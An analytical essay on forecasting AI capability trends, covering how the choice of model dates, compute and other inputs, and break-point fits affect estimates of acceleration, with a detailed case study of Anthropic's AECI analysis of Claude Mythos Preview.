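Someone preparing for the first AI system with a dangerous ability should forecast the frontier, because it doesn't matter which company gets there. The forecast should still use each developer's slope. If a company is 6 points behind the leader and gaining on it by 12 points a year, it will take the lead in six months, and a line through past records would not predict this.

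When the suspected cause of a regime change operates inside one company, such as its own models speeding up its research, it is better to fit only the fastest developer, because including competitors would dilute the effect. But that developer may be improving quickly because it is behind and can copy known methods, so its slope is safest to extrapolate once it has kept up the pace while in the lead.

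Forecasts for the whole industry, or for several years ahead, should use the field's shared slope unless there is good evidence that differences between developers' slopes last. If those differences are permanent, the fastest developer eventually determines the frontier's pace, but if they fade, the frontier returns to the shared rate, as in the example with A and B.

Comparing companies can also test a proposed cause of faster progress. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if help from AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large speed-up too, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI's figures showed researchers using far more AI, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 sees this as evidence against METR's conclusion but allows that OpenAI might be following a different strategy. The number of experiments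 is only an indirect measure of progress, so comparing OpenAI's later scores with its own earlier trend would be a better test.

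## Dating a model by announcement, release or end of training

Trend lines usually place each model at its release date, although the developer may have finished it months earlier. The right date depends on what the trend is meant to measure.

| Date | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| End of training | How fast is research advancing? |
| First internal use | When could the model start to affect its developer's own work? |
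| Announcement | When did outsiders learn that this level of ability was possible? |
| Limited release | When did selected customers or partners get it? |
| General release | How fast does the public get new capabilities? |

The end of a model's training, its announcement and its release can be months apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a different version on 16 April 2025. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to a group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

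### Matching the date to the version

The end of training is an imprecise date because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. GPT-4's published scores belong to the version OpenAI released in March 2023, after months of further work. Plotting them at August 2022, when the main run ended, would credit the model with abilities it may not have had yet. Plotting the released o3's score at the December 2024 announcement creates the same problem.

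Mythos Preview's lead over the trend depended more on the version tested than on the date used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. The two versions were therefore roughly four months of progress apart, although Anthropic's staff had received the first early version only six weeks before the April announcement.

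METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours on an early version of the model from February or March, while Anthropic's AECI score is for the April version. The blog post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that this difference confused some readers. It gives a predicted time horizon of 40.3 hours based on the AECI score, so METR's lower figure made the jump look smaller than expected.

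### The dates on published plots

METR and Epoch AI normally use release dates. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, GPT-4 is dated 14 March 2023 and o3 is dated 16 April 2025. Anthropic checked its AECI trend by refitting the index "at each historical release date", so it presumably plots release dates too. For Mythos Preview, the release date would have to be 7 April, the date of its limited release.

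Three of the first four record-setting models in Epoch AI's data on the 2024 speed-up (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) were never released. Their dates, between December 2021 and January 2022, seem to be when the developers made their results public. The start of the series therefore uses a different kind of date from the rest.

Even release dates can vary slightly. Epoch AI dates the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 in that analysis and to 31 March in another. At 15 points a year, those nine days amount to only about 0.4 points.

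### How a date changes the residual

Moving a model to an earlier date raises its residual by the slope multiplied by the size of the move. On a trend of 15 points a year, two months are worth

$$15 \times \frac{2}{12} = 2.5 \text{ points},$$

which is as large as the scatter in the running example. For time horizons with a doubling time of four months, the same change is worth half a doubling. Dates matter more when progress is fast. At 29 points a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace on the AECI, two months are worth 4.8 points.

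Dating o3 by its announcement instead of its release would raise its residual by 4.8 points on a trend of 15 points a year, which is almost as large as the 5-point surprise in the running example. o1 came out on 17 December 2024, three days before o3 was announced, so the frontier would also appear to have risen by 4.4 points in three days.

GPT-4, dated by its release, was about 5 points above the line through Epoch AI's first nine records. Moving it to August 2022, when its training ended, would put it almost 10 points above the same line. The move would also lengthen the gap before the next record in those data, set by Claude 3 Opus, from less than a year to 18 months. Part of that increase is artificial, because Claude 3 Opus is still dated by its release and must have finished training earlier.

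### Constant and shrinking delays

If every developer releases every model four months after training, the trend line moves four months to the right and its slope stays the same. A change in research pace would then show up four months late in the release data. An analyst who finds a break in release dates should therefore look for its cause earlier. A new training method that developers adopted in the month of the break probably came too late to explain it.

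A delay that changes over time does affect the slope. Suppose research advances by 15 points a year, and developers train a series of models over 36 months. They release the first model seven months after training and the last after only two. The release dates then span 36 − 7 + 2 = 31 months. The models gain 45 points over that period, so the apparent slope is

$$\frac{45}{31/12} \approx 17.4 \text{ points a year},$$

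which is 16% too high as a measure of research. A doubling time of four months would similarly appear to be 3.4 months. If the delay instead grew from two months to seven, the release dates would span 41 months and the slope would appear to be 13.2 points a year.

The faster slope is real for the public, who get new capabilities sooner. But it can't continue for long, because the delay can't fall below zero. Once the delay stops shrinking, the slope returns to 15 points a year, on a line that stays five months ahead of the old one. The faster slope was a one-time shift spread over time, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would have overestimated later progress.

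A shrinking delay between training and release could easily produce a small change in the measured trend. Shortening the delay by one month over nine months of releases would turn a four-month doubling time into an apparent 3.6 months. But shrinking delays can't explain the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI's faster line covers about 19 months of releases, with a slope 1.85 times the earlier one. If research had not sped up, those models would have to have finished training over a span of almost 36 months, so the delay would have had to shrink by about 16 months, and even GPT-4's delay was only seven months.

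Irregular delays add scatter, about 2.5 points if the delays typically vary by two months and the slope is 15 points a year. A model that a developer holds back for extra safety testing can therefore look disappointing on release, and a rushed one can look like a breakthrough. Irregular delays also flatten the fitted line slightly, by about 4% in the eight-model example.

### Released and unreleased models in one series

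A series of public models can hide a change for as long as developers keep their best models private. The ECI records described earlier go from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to Claude Fable 5 in June, with no entry for Mythos Preview. Someone who used only those records would have missed a disputed jump that Anthropic had already reported. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR adds a model to its public plot only once the model is public.

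Including internal models fills this gap, but it can create a false acceleration. Suppose research advances steadily by 15 points a year and developers always release a model four months after training. An analyst plots the released models at their release dates, then adds a new internal model at the end of its training. The new model lands 5 points above the line because the line is four months behind research. That 5-point difference is as large as the surprise that raised the slope by 7% with eight earlier models and by 41% with three, even though research has not sped up in this example.

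More internal models would seem to confirm the surprise, because each would also land 5 points above the old line. Suppose an analyst has seven released models two months apart, followed by four internal ones at the same spacing. The change in how the models are dated causes a single step up, but fitting two lines that meet at the last released model gives slopes of 16.6 and 22.6 points a year, an apparent speed-up of 36%.

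The same mistake is possible with just two models. *Over eight months of progress in two* measures from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 to the announcement of Mythos Preview 61 days later, so it uses a public date for both models. Measuring to the first internal use of Mythos Preview instead would leave only 19 days and make the pace look more than three times as fast. A fair comparison would also date Opus 4.6 by its first internal use, which was probably well before its release.

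Dates are a particular concern in METR's study of Anthropic's pace because it used data on both released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), gives training dates for four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three that finished training between July and October 2026. If METR plotted those three by training date and the rest by release date, each month of the usual delay between training and release would add about 2.4 points to the three models' residuals at the recent pace.

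The two unreleased models that dprkay matched to public ones by date may be exceptions. The newest model, which finished training in September or October, has the most uncertain position. Replotting it at plausible release dates would show how much of the speed-up remains.

### Fitting the trend under several dates

The best approach is to fit a separate trend for each kind of date. A forecast of what the public will be able to use should rely mainly on general release dates. A claim that research has sped up should also hold when the models are dated by the end of training or first internal use. If it holds only for release dates, the likelier explanation is that developers are releasing models sooner after training.

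Developers rarely publish training dates, so most of these dates have to be estimated as intervals. Training must have ended after the newest material in the training data was produced and before the finished version was first used internally. A model's name may also help. The full name of Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's data contains the date 1 November 2025, which is 23 days before its release and may be when Anthropic fixed that version. An analyst can then randomly draw a date for each model from its interval, refit the trend line and repeat this many times.

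Drawing each date independently can make the slope look too certain, because delays may change together. In the eight-model example, suppose we know only that each delay was between one and seven months. With independent draws, the slope typically varies by about 1.2 points a year. But research advanced by only 12 points a year if the delay shrank steadily from seven months to one over the two years of releases, and by 20 if it grew steadily from one month to seven. The results should include both cases, even if neither is likely.

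The next table applies the same idea to the nine ECI records before o1-mini. The six-month shift is an assumption, and the three unreleased models may have finished training earlier or later.

| Dates used | Slope before o1-mini, points a year |
|---|---|
| As published | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 moved to August 2022 | 7.8 |
| Three unreleased models moved back six months | 7.3 |
| Both changes | 7.0 |

Each change lowers the earlier slope and would make the 2024 speed-up look larger. Better dates for the later models could make it look smaller. If shrinking delays had inflated the later slope by 16%, correcting for them would lower it from 15.5 to 13.3 points a year, still 1.6 times the published earlier slope. The choice of dates therefore affects the exact ratio much more than the conclusion that the pace rose.

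An analyst can fit released and unreleased models together by adding a term that raises the predicted score of every unreleased model by the same amount. This term accounts for the usual lead of internal models, but estimating it requires unreleased models from both before and after the suspected break. If they all come after the break, the lead and a faster slope explain much of the same excess over the earlier trend. Training dates for a developer's older models would then be more useful than another score for its newest one.

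## Explaining a jump by compute and other inputs

Even after an analyst has settled the window, the models and the dates, a surprising score may have an ordinary cause, such as a developer using far more computing power than usual. The third premise of the argument from one surprising model is that no such one-off input explains the gap. To test this premise, the analyst predicts the score from what went into the model.

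Four inputs matter most. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model on text. Reinforcement-learning compute is used in a later stage, when the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a question, and it rises with the amount of text the model writes. Algorithmic efficiency comes from better methods and data, which produce the same ability with less compute.

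### Predicting a score from its inputs

A simple version of the prediction is log-linear:

$$y_i = a + \beta_C\log_2 C_i + \beta_R\log_2 R_i + \beta_I\log_2 I_i + \beta_E\log_2 E_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*C*, *R* and *I* are the compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and *E* is algorithmic efficiency. Each *β* is the number of points a model gains when that input doubles. The release date no longer appears because, on this view, scores rise in a straight line only when the inputs grow exponentially. The slope of the trend is the sum, over all four inputs, of doublings per year times *β*.

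In the running example, the trend rises by 15 points a year. Suppose pretraining compute normally grows fourfold a year, close to the historical three- to fourfold rate that *METR Time Horizons* cites, and each doubling adds 1.5 points. Compute then accounts for 3 of the 15 points, and the other inputs account for 12.

The surprising model at month 2 is 5 points above the line. Suppose its developer used five times as much pretraining compute as for the model at month 0, which is 2.32 doublings. A third of a doubling would have happened in two months anyway, and the trend line already includes it. The extra compute therefore explains

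$$1.5 \times (2.32 - 0.33) \approx 3.0 \text{ points},$$

and 2 points remain unexplained. That is less than the usual scatter of 2.5 points. If the 3 points are a one-off, only the remainder should go into the eight-model fit, where it raises the slope by 0.4 points a year instead of 1.1.

How much of the jump compute explains depends heavily on *β*. If each doubling of compute adds 1 point, the extra compute explains 2 of the 5 points, and if each doubling adds 2, it explains 4.

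### Usual growth, a single boost and faster growth

The effect of those 3 points on the forecast depends on how compute grows afterwards. The table shows how many points above the old line come from pretraining compute alone.

| Pretraining compute | Month 2 | Month 14 | Month 26 | Long-run slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth a year, as before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fivefold rise, then fourfold growth a year | +3 | +3 | +3 | 15 |
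| Fivefold rise, then none until the old path catches up | +3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Sixteenfold growth a year from month 0 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +6.5 | 18 |

If an input such as compute grew at its usual rate, it explains none of a surprising jump, however large the input was. When compute grows fourfold a year, nearly every flagship model is its developer's biggest yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports that in July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, called its work on Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", which could be true of a run exactly on trend.

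A single fivefold rise in compute produces a lasting jump if normal growth resumes from the higher level, and a temporary one if the developer only spent next year's budget early. The long-run growth rate stays the same in both cases. No developer could repeat such a rise every two months, because compute would then grow more than 15,000-fold in a year.

If compute starts growing faster, a score explained by compute supports a regime change rather than ruling one out. But faster compute growth is a poor explanation for a sudden jump. Even sixteenfold growth a year adds only half a point to the score by month 2 and eventually raises the slope by just 20%.

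Compute that a developer spends on experiments, unlike compute spent on training, improves later models by speeding up the search for better algorithms, so it can change the slope of the trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, examines AI's share in Anthropic's research speed-up. The paper uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling research compute alone would raise the pace by 37%.

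### Why outsiders struggle to measure the inputs

The effects of compute and algorithmic efficiency cannot be cleanly separated, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented company that trains one model on 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another on 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the old ones might match the result with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would make the new ones only 2.5 times as efficient.

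At 1.5 points per doubling, the 2026 model is 5 points better. More compute accounts for 2.4 of those points, better algorithms for 2.0, and the interaction between the two for 0.6. The log-linear equation has no interaction term, so an analyst can credit the 0.6 points to either input.

A regression on past models rarely shows how much of a jump compute explains, because compute and efficiency both rise with time and their effects can't be separated in a short series. Ho and colleagues built their capability index without compute data, so explaining its scores by compute is at least not circular. The larger problem is that developers seldom publish compute figures.

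Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) adds that outsiders had often overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

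Vladimir Nesov, an outside forecaster, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially trained on about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Within a day, Nesov revised this estimate, considering a figure about four times lower in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Half as many chips would account for one factor of two, and a more precise number format, in which the same chips perform about half as many operations, would account for the other.

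A fourfold error is two doublings, or 3 points in the running example, which is the entire gain that the fivefold rise in compute explained. Anthropic's disclosure also covers only "most" models. Nesov points out that its largest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the disclosure can't be used to explain the score of any particular model.

### Similar loss, different scores

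Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it measures the joint result of compute and algorithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.761 to 47%.

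OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. The table combines both sets of figures with AECI scores, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so losses can be meaningfully compared only within a company.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
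| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.5 points over 3.5 Sonnet with no visible change in loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's case some of the gain probably belongs to inference compute, because o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4.5 shows the reverse pattern, with a clearly lower loss than o3 and a score 12 points worse. The scores of Ho and colleagues put the four OpenAI models in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks.

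More recent Claude models show that a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points, but its loss fell by 0.011. An analyst who estimated points per unit of loss from the first pair would have predicted a gain of about 26 points for Fable 5.2.

### Google's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon

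Google has attributed one of its models' jumps to inputs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a general intelligence index. More than seven months earlier, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class had scored 30. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had since reached 41, so almost half of the 23-point gap came from comparing Argon with an old model.

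Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

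A steady index with one model above the trend looks more like an outlier or a step than a change of slope. But an outsider can't classify the compute without knowing how much Google used for Argon and how fast that amount normally grows. Organisational investment is even harder to check, since it has no obvious unit and can't go into the equation.

Delay is a poor explanation for the above-trend score. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Argon came out after months of delays and a leadership shake-up. Delays make the gap from the previous flagship look bigger, because several months of progress arrive at once. But the trend line keeps rising during a delay, so a late model should look worse relative to the trend.

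Inference compute may have contributed to the jump. Artificial Analysis found that Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000. That gap of 1.2 doublings is between two companies' models. Token use could help explain Google's jump only if Argon used more tokens than earlier Gemini models did.

In a November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Such help would speed up algorithmic progress and could raise the slope of the trend, whereas a single increase in training compute would not.

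Both accounts could be true if the help became important only after Argon, or if it contributed to progress without making progress faster than before. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on an index that Google tracked over time. If that index has since risen above its earlier trend over several models, Kavukcuoglu's explanation becomes much more plausible.

### Reinforcement learning from a small base

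According to the best-known argument that a faster trend was a one-off, the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of training compute and so could not keep growing faster than total training compute for long.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it and grows sixteenfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 4%, 16% and then 64% after three years, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the total. If each doubling is worth 3 points, the extra growth adds 6 points a year to the trend for those three years. The trend then returns to its old slope, 18 points higher than it would have been. This would look like a change in slope in three years of data, but more like a step in ten.

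The date of the slowdown depends on the starting share, which outsiders don't know. If this growth began in September 2024, a starting share of 1% puts the slowdown in September 2027, while 10% puts it in January 2026.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. If so, the two years of 3.5-month doublings before the slowdown would have left time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One reader saw signs of this pattern in METR's 80% time horizons, which seemed to rise quickly up to o3 and then return to their earlier growth rate from a higher level. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was so surprising, was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. The post's author wanted more data because the 50% horizons showed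 no similar slowdown.

nostalgebraist, who holds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, suggests that reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups and reached Anthropic later. The explanation has the advantage of covering both episodes, whereas AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained 7.6 points over its predecessor with no visible change in loss by February 2025. Some of the benefit had therefore reached Anthropic earlier, and the delay has to apply to most of the scaling rather than its start.

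The main reply is that another input can take over when reinforcement learning slows. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining then started to improve quickly just when, according to the argument, reinforcement learning should have slowed.

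If this is right, the continued growth of METR's time horizons through November 2026 counts against the forecast of slower progress but not against the claim about reinforcement learning, because one term in the equation may have shrunk while another grew, leaving the slope about the same.

However, a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes a METR research note that found no break in either the ECI or METR's own index to match the timing of the change in loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have relied more on this ability in some periods and more on predicting text well in others. METR offers this only as a hypothesis. It fits a shift from reinforcement learning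 to pretraining, but a loose connection between loss and benchmark scores would produce the same data.

The improvement in pretraining may itself be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a fall of about 0.16, so the normal rate would have to be roughly 0.06 a year. That is almost three times the rate before 2026, so gw's explanation works only if the backlog had hidden most of OpenAI's underlying progress.

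The loss data have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small set of test text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. About half of its fall since April comes from a single unreleased model.

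### Can an analyst always find an input?

An analyst who looks for a special input behind a surprising model will probably find one. Suppose there are six candidate inputs, and each is unusually high in one in five models, independently of the others. About 74% of models would then have at least one unusual input, including models exactly on the trend line. Finding that a surprising model used extra compute is therefore weak evidence that compute explains the jump, unless ordinary models used less.

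A flexible *β* makes the problem worse in the OpenAI comparison. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.141 lower than o3's. At the same rate, pretraining should have added about 50 points, but the AECI rose by only 27, to 176.4. An analyst who already knew the score could choose a rate of 1.9 and conclude that pretraining explained the whole gain. A rate of 1 would attribute about half the gain to reinforcement learning, and nothing in this comparison favours either rate.

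The objection is therefore right about explanations that analysts build after seeing the score. It is weaker when they estimate *β* from other models, measure the inputs separately and do the same accounting for releases that were on trend or disappointing. GPT-4.5 is a useful example of a disappointing release because its lower loss would have led an analyst to expect a score above o3's. Anyone who attributes later jumps to pretraining also has to explain why GPT-4.5 fell short.

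A claim that an input was a one-off should also include a forecast. After a single fivefold rise in compute, later models should either stay a constant distance above the old trend line or fall back to it. If the distance keeps growing, either the explanation is wrong or some other input has sped up, and the analyst should identify that input before the next score comes out. The reinforcement-learning argument meets this standard better than most because *METR Time Horizons* attached dates to its forecast.

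## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also reported that its models had recently begun improving faster. People debating this speed-up relied mostly on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, because the model was near the limit of METR's scale.

Anthropic looked for a speed-up because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to speed up progress so much that roughly two years' worth happens in one. Anthropic uses the AECI as a first check, because AI can't have sped up progress if capabilities aren't rising any faster. If they are rising faster, Anthropic still has to find out why, since extra staff, better tools or more compute could have the same effect.

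### How Anthropic calculates the AECI

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and added benchmarks of its own. The version in the Mythos Preview system card covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal and external data. Anthropic published the first scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the plot.

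Anthropic calculated the error bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. This range is probably too narrow, because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks and so their results vary less than results from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread across 80% subsets is half the true standard error. An AECI score is more complicated, but a similar correction should apply. The error bars also don't account for bias in the whole collection. If Anthropic tracks unusually many coding benchmarks, nearly every subset will contain unusually many too.

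Mythos Preview's score has wide error bars because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model. Anthropic rescored it in June at 158.9, with an interval of 156.2 to 162.8.

### The slope ratios

Anthropic looked for a speed-up by fitting two lines to its record-setting models, one before a break date and one after. It tried a break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the fits that gave those two values, with slopes in points a year.

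| Break at | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break date by ten weeks more than doubled the ratio. The earlier slope hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later line. With a break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. If the two lines meet at the break date, as they do in the fits by Ho and colleagues, the later slope is

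$$b_{\text{after}} = b_{\text{before}} + \frac{r}{\Delta t},$$

where *r* is the height of Mythos Preview above the earlier line and Δ*t* is the time since the break. That time was 61 days, or a sixth of a year, so each point of surprise adds 6 points a year to the later slope. Working backwards from 67.4 gives a surprise of about 8.6 points.

The ratio is also very sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 30 days later, the ratio would have been 2.9 instead of 4.3.

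### A single line through the same models

Nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic published another fit in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The models go back to Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, so their number and spacing are close to those in the earlier example of eight models over two years. In that example, each point of surprise raised the slope of a single line by 0.22 points a year. Here the increase is

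$$\Delta b \approx 5.8 \times 0.22 \approx 1.3 \text{ points a year}.$$

The slope rises about 10%, from 13.6 to 14.9. With the same two numbers, the formula for a break at Opus 4.6 gives a later slope of 48 points a year, 3.6 times the earlier one. The next table shows how sensitive each method is to the newest score. The last column applies that sensitivity to the 6.7-point width of Mythos Preview's June interval.

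| Method | Change in latest slope per extra point for Mythos Preview | Range of slopes across its interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.22 points a year | 1.5 points a year |
| Break at Opus 4.5 | about 2.4 | about 16 |
| Break at Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | 40 |

The methods differ because they start from different assumptions. Fitting a single line assumes that the rate has never changed, so most of the surprise counts as scatter. Fitting a break at Opus 4.6 assumes that the rate changed then and that the change explains the whole surprise. A one-time step of 5.8 points, with the slope still at 13.6, fits all nine scores exactly as well as the slope of 48 does, because both pass through the only score after the break.

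Anthropic's revision of the index changed the slope of the trend line more than adding Mythos Preview did. The line through Opus 4.6 rose by 15.7 points a year in the first system card and by 13.6 in the version nine days later, a drop of 2.1, compared with a change of 1.3 from adding Mythos Preview. The revision also reduced the implied surprise from 8.6 points to 5.8, or from 6.6 months of progress to 5.1. Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds data, and says such shifts are well within its error bars.

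### Whether earlier models looked like breaks

A break placed just before the newest model will often produce a high ratio by chance. Anthropic ran a sensible check for this, a walk-forward analysis that recalculated the index as of each past release date using only the data available at the time. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, Mythos Preview's apparent break would mean little. Anthropic reported running this analysis but did not publish the result.

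The AECI scores listed earlier for three Sonnet models allow a crude substitute. Scores rose at 8.5 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024), then at 22 points a year between 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a ratio of 2.6. Anthropic describes its trend up to Opus 4.6 as steady, though an analyst could have announced a dramatic acceleration in February 2025. This comparison uses revised scores and leaves out Claude 3 Opus, so it can't replace the real check, but it suggests that a ratio between 2 and 3 is unremarkable with so few models.

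Mythos Preview's 5.8-point surprise is still unusually large. It is about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained about 3 points more than four months of ordinary progress would have given it.

Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. It used the ones its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that another reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It also tried leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. Anthropic says in its description of the method that these tests were meant to confirm that the slope ratio is relatively stable, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. It gave no figures for the tests, so readers can't tell how stable the ratio was.

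The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was similar on two sets of benchmarks. It was about 4.5 points in the April figures and 4.2 in May, when Anthropic scored models on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25.

### Anthropic's case against an AI-driven doubling

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but denied that AI had doubled its pace of progress. It gave four reasons.

One was that the gains Anthropic could identify came from advances made by people. It interviewed those involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It told outside reviewers more, but everyone else has to trust the company. Interviews are also a better way to find out who had an idea than to measure how much AI sped up the coding and testing around it.

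Anthropic also pointed out that the bend reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come mostly from earlier models. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the bend, but earlier models may still have contributed to it. If Mythos Preview sped up research, the effect would appear only in later models.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers still need compute to test ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the observed productivity gain, or about a 40-fold gain. If the pace is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times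 as fast.

Others think productivity matters more. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that a true productivity gain of 1.6 times, Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview, would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. This implies that the speedup is the productivity gain raised to the power 0.39. The fourfold gain that staff estimated would then make progress only 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a sixfold gain.

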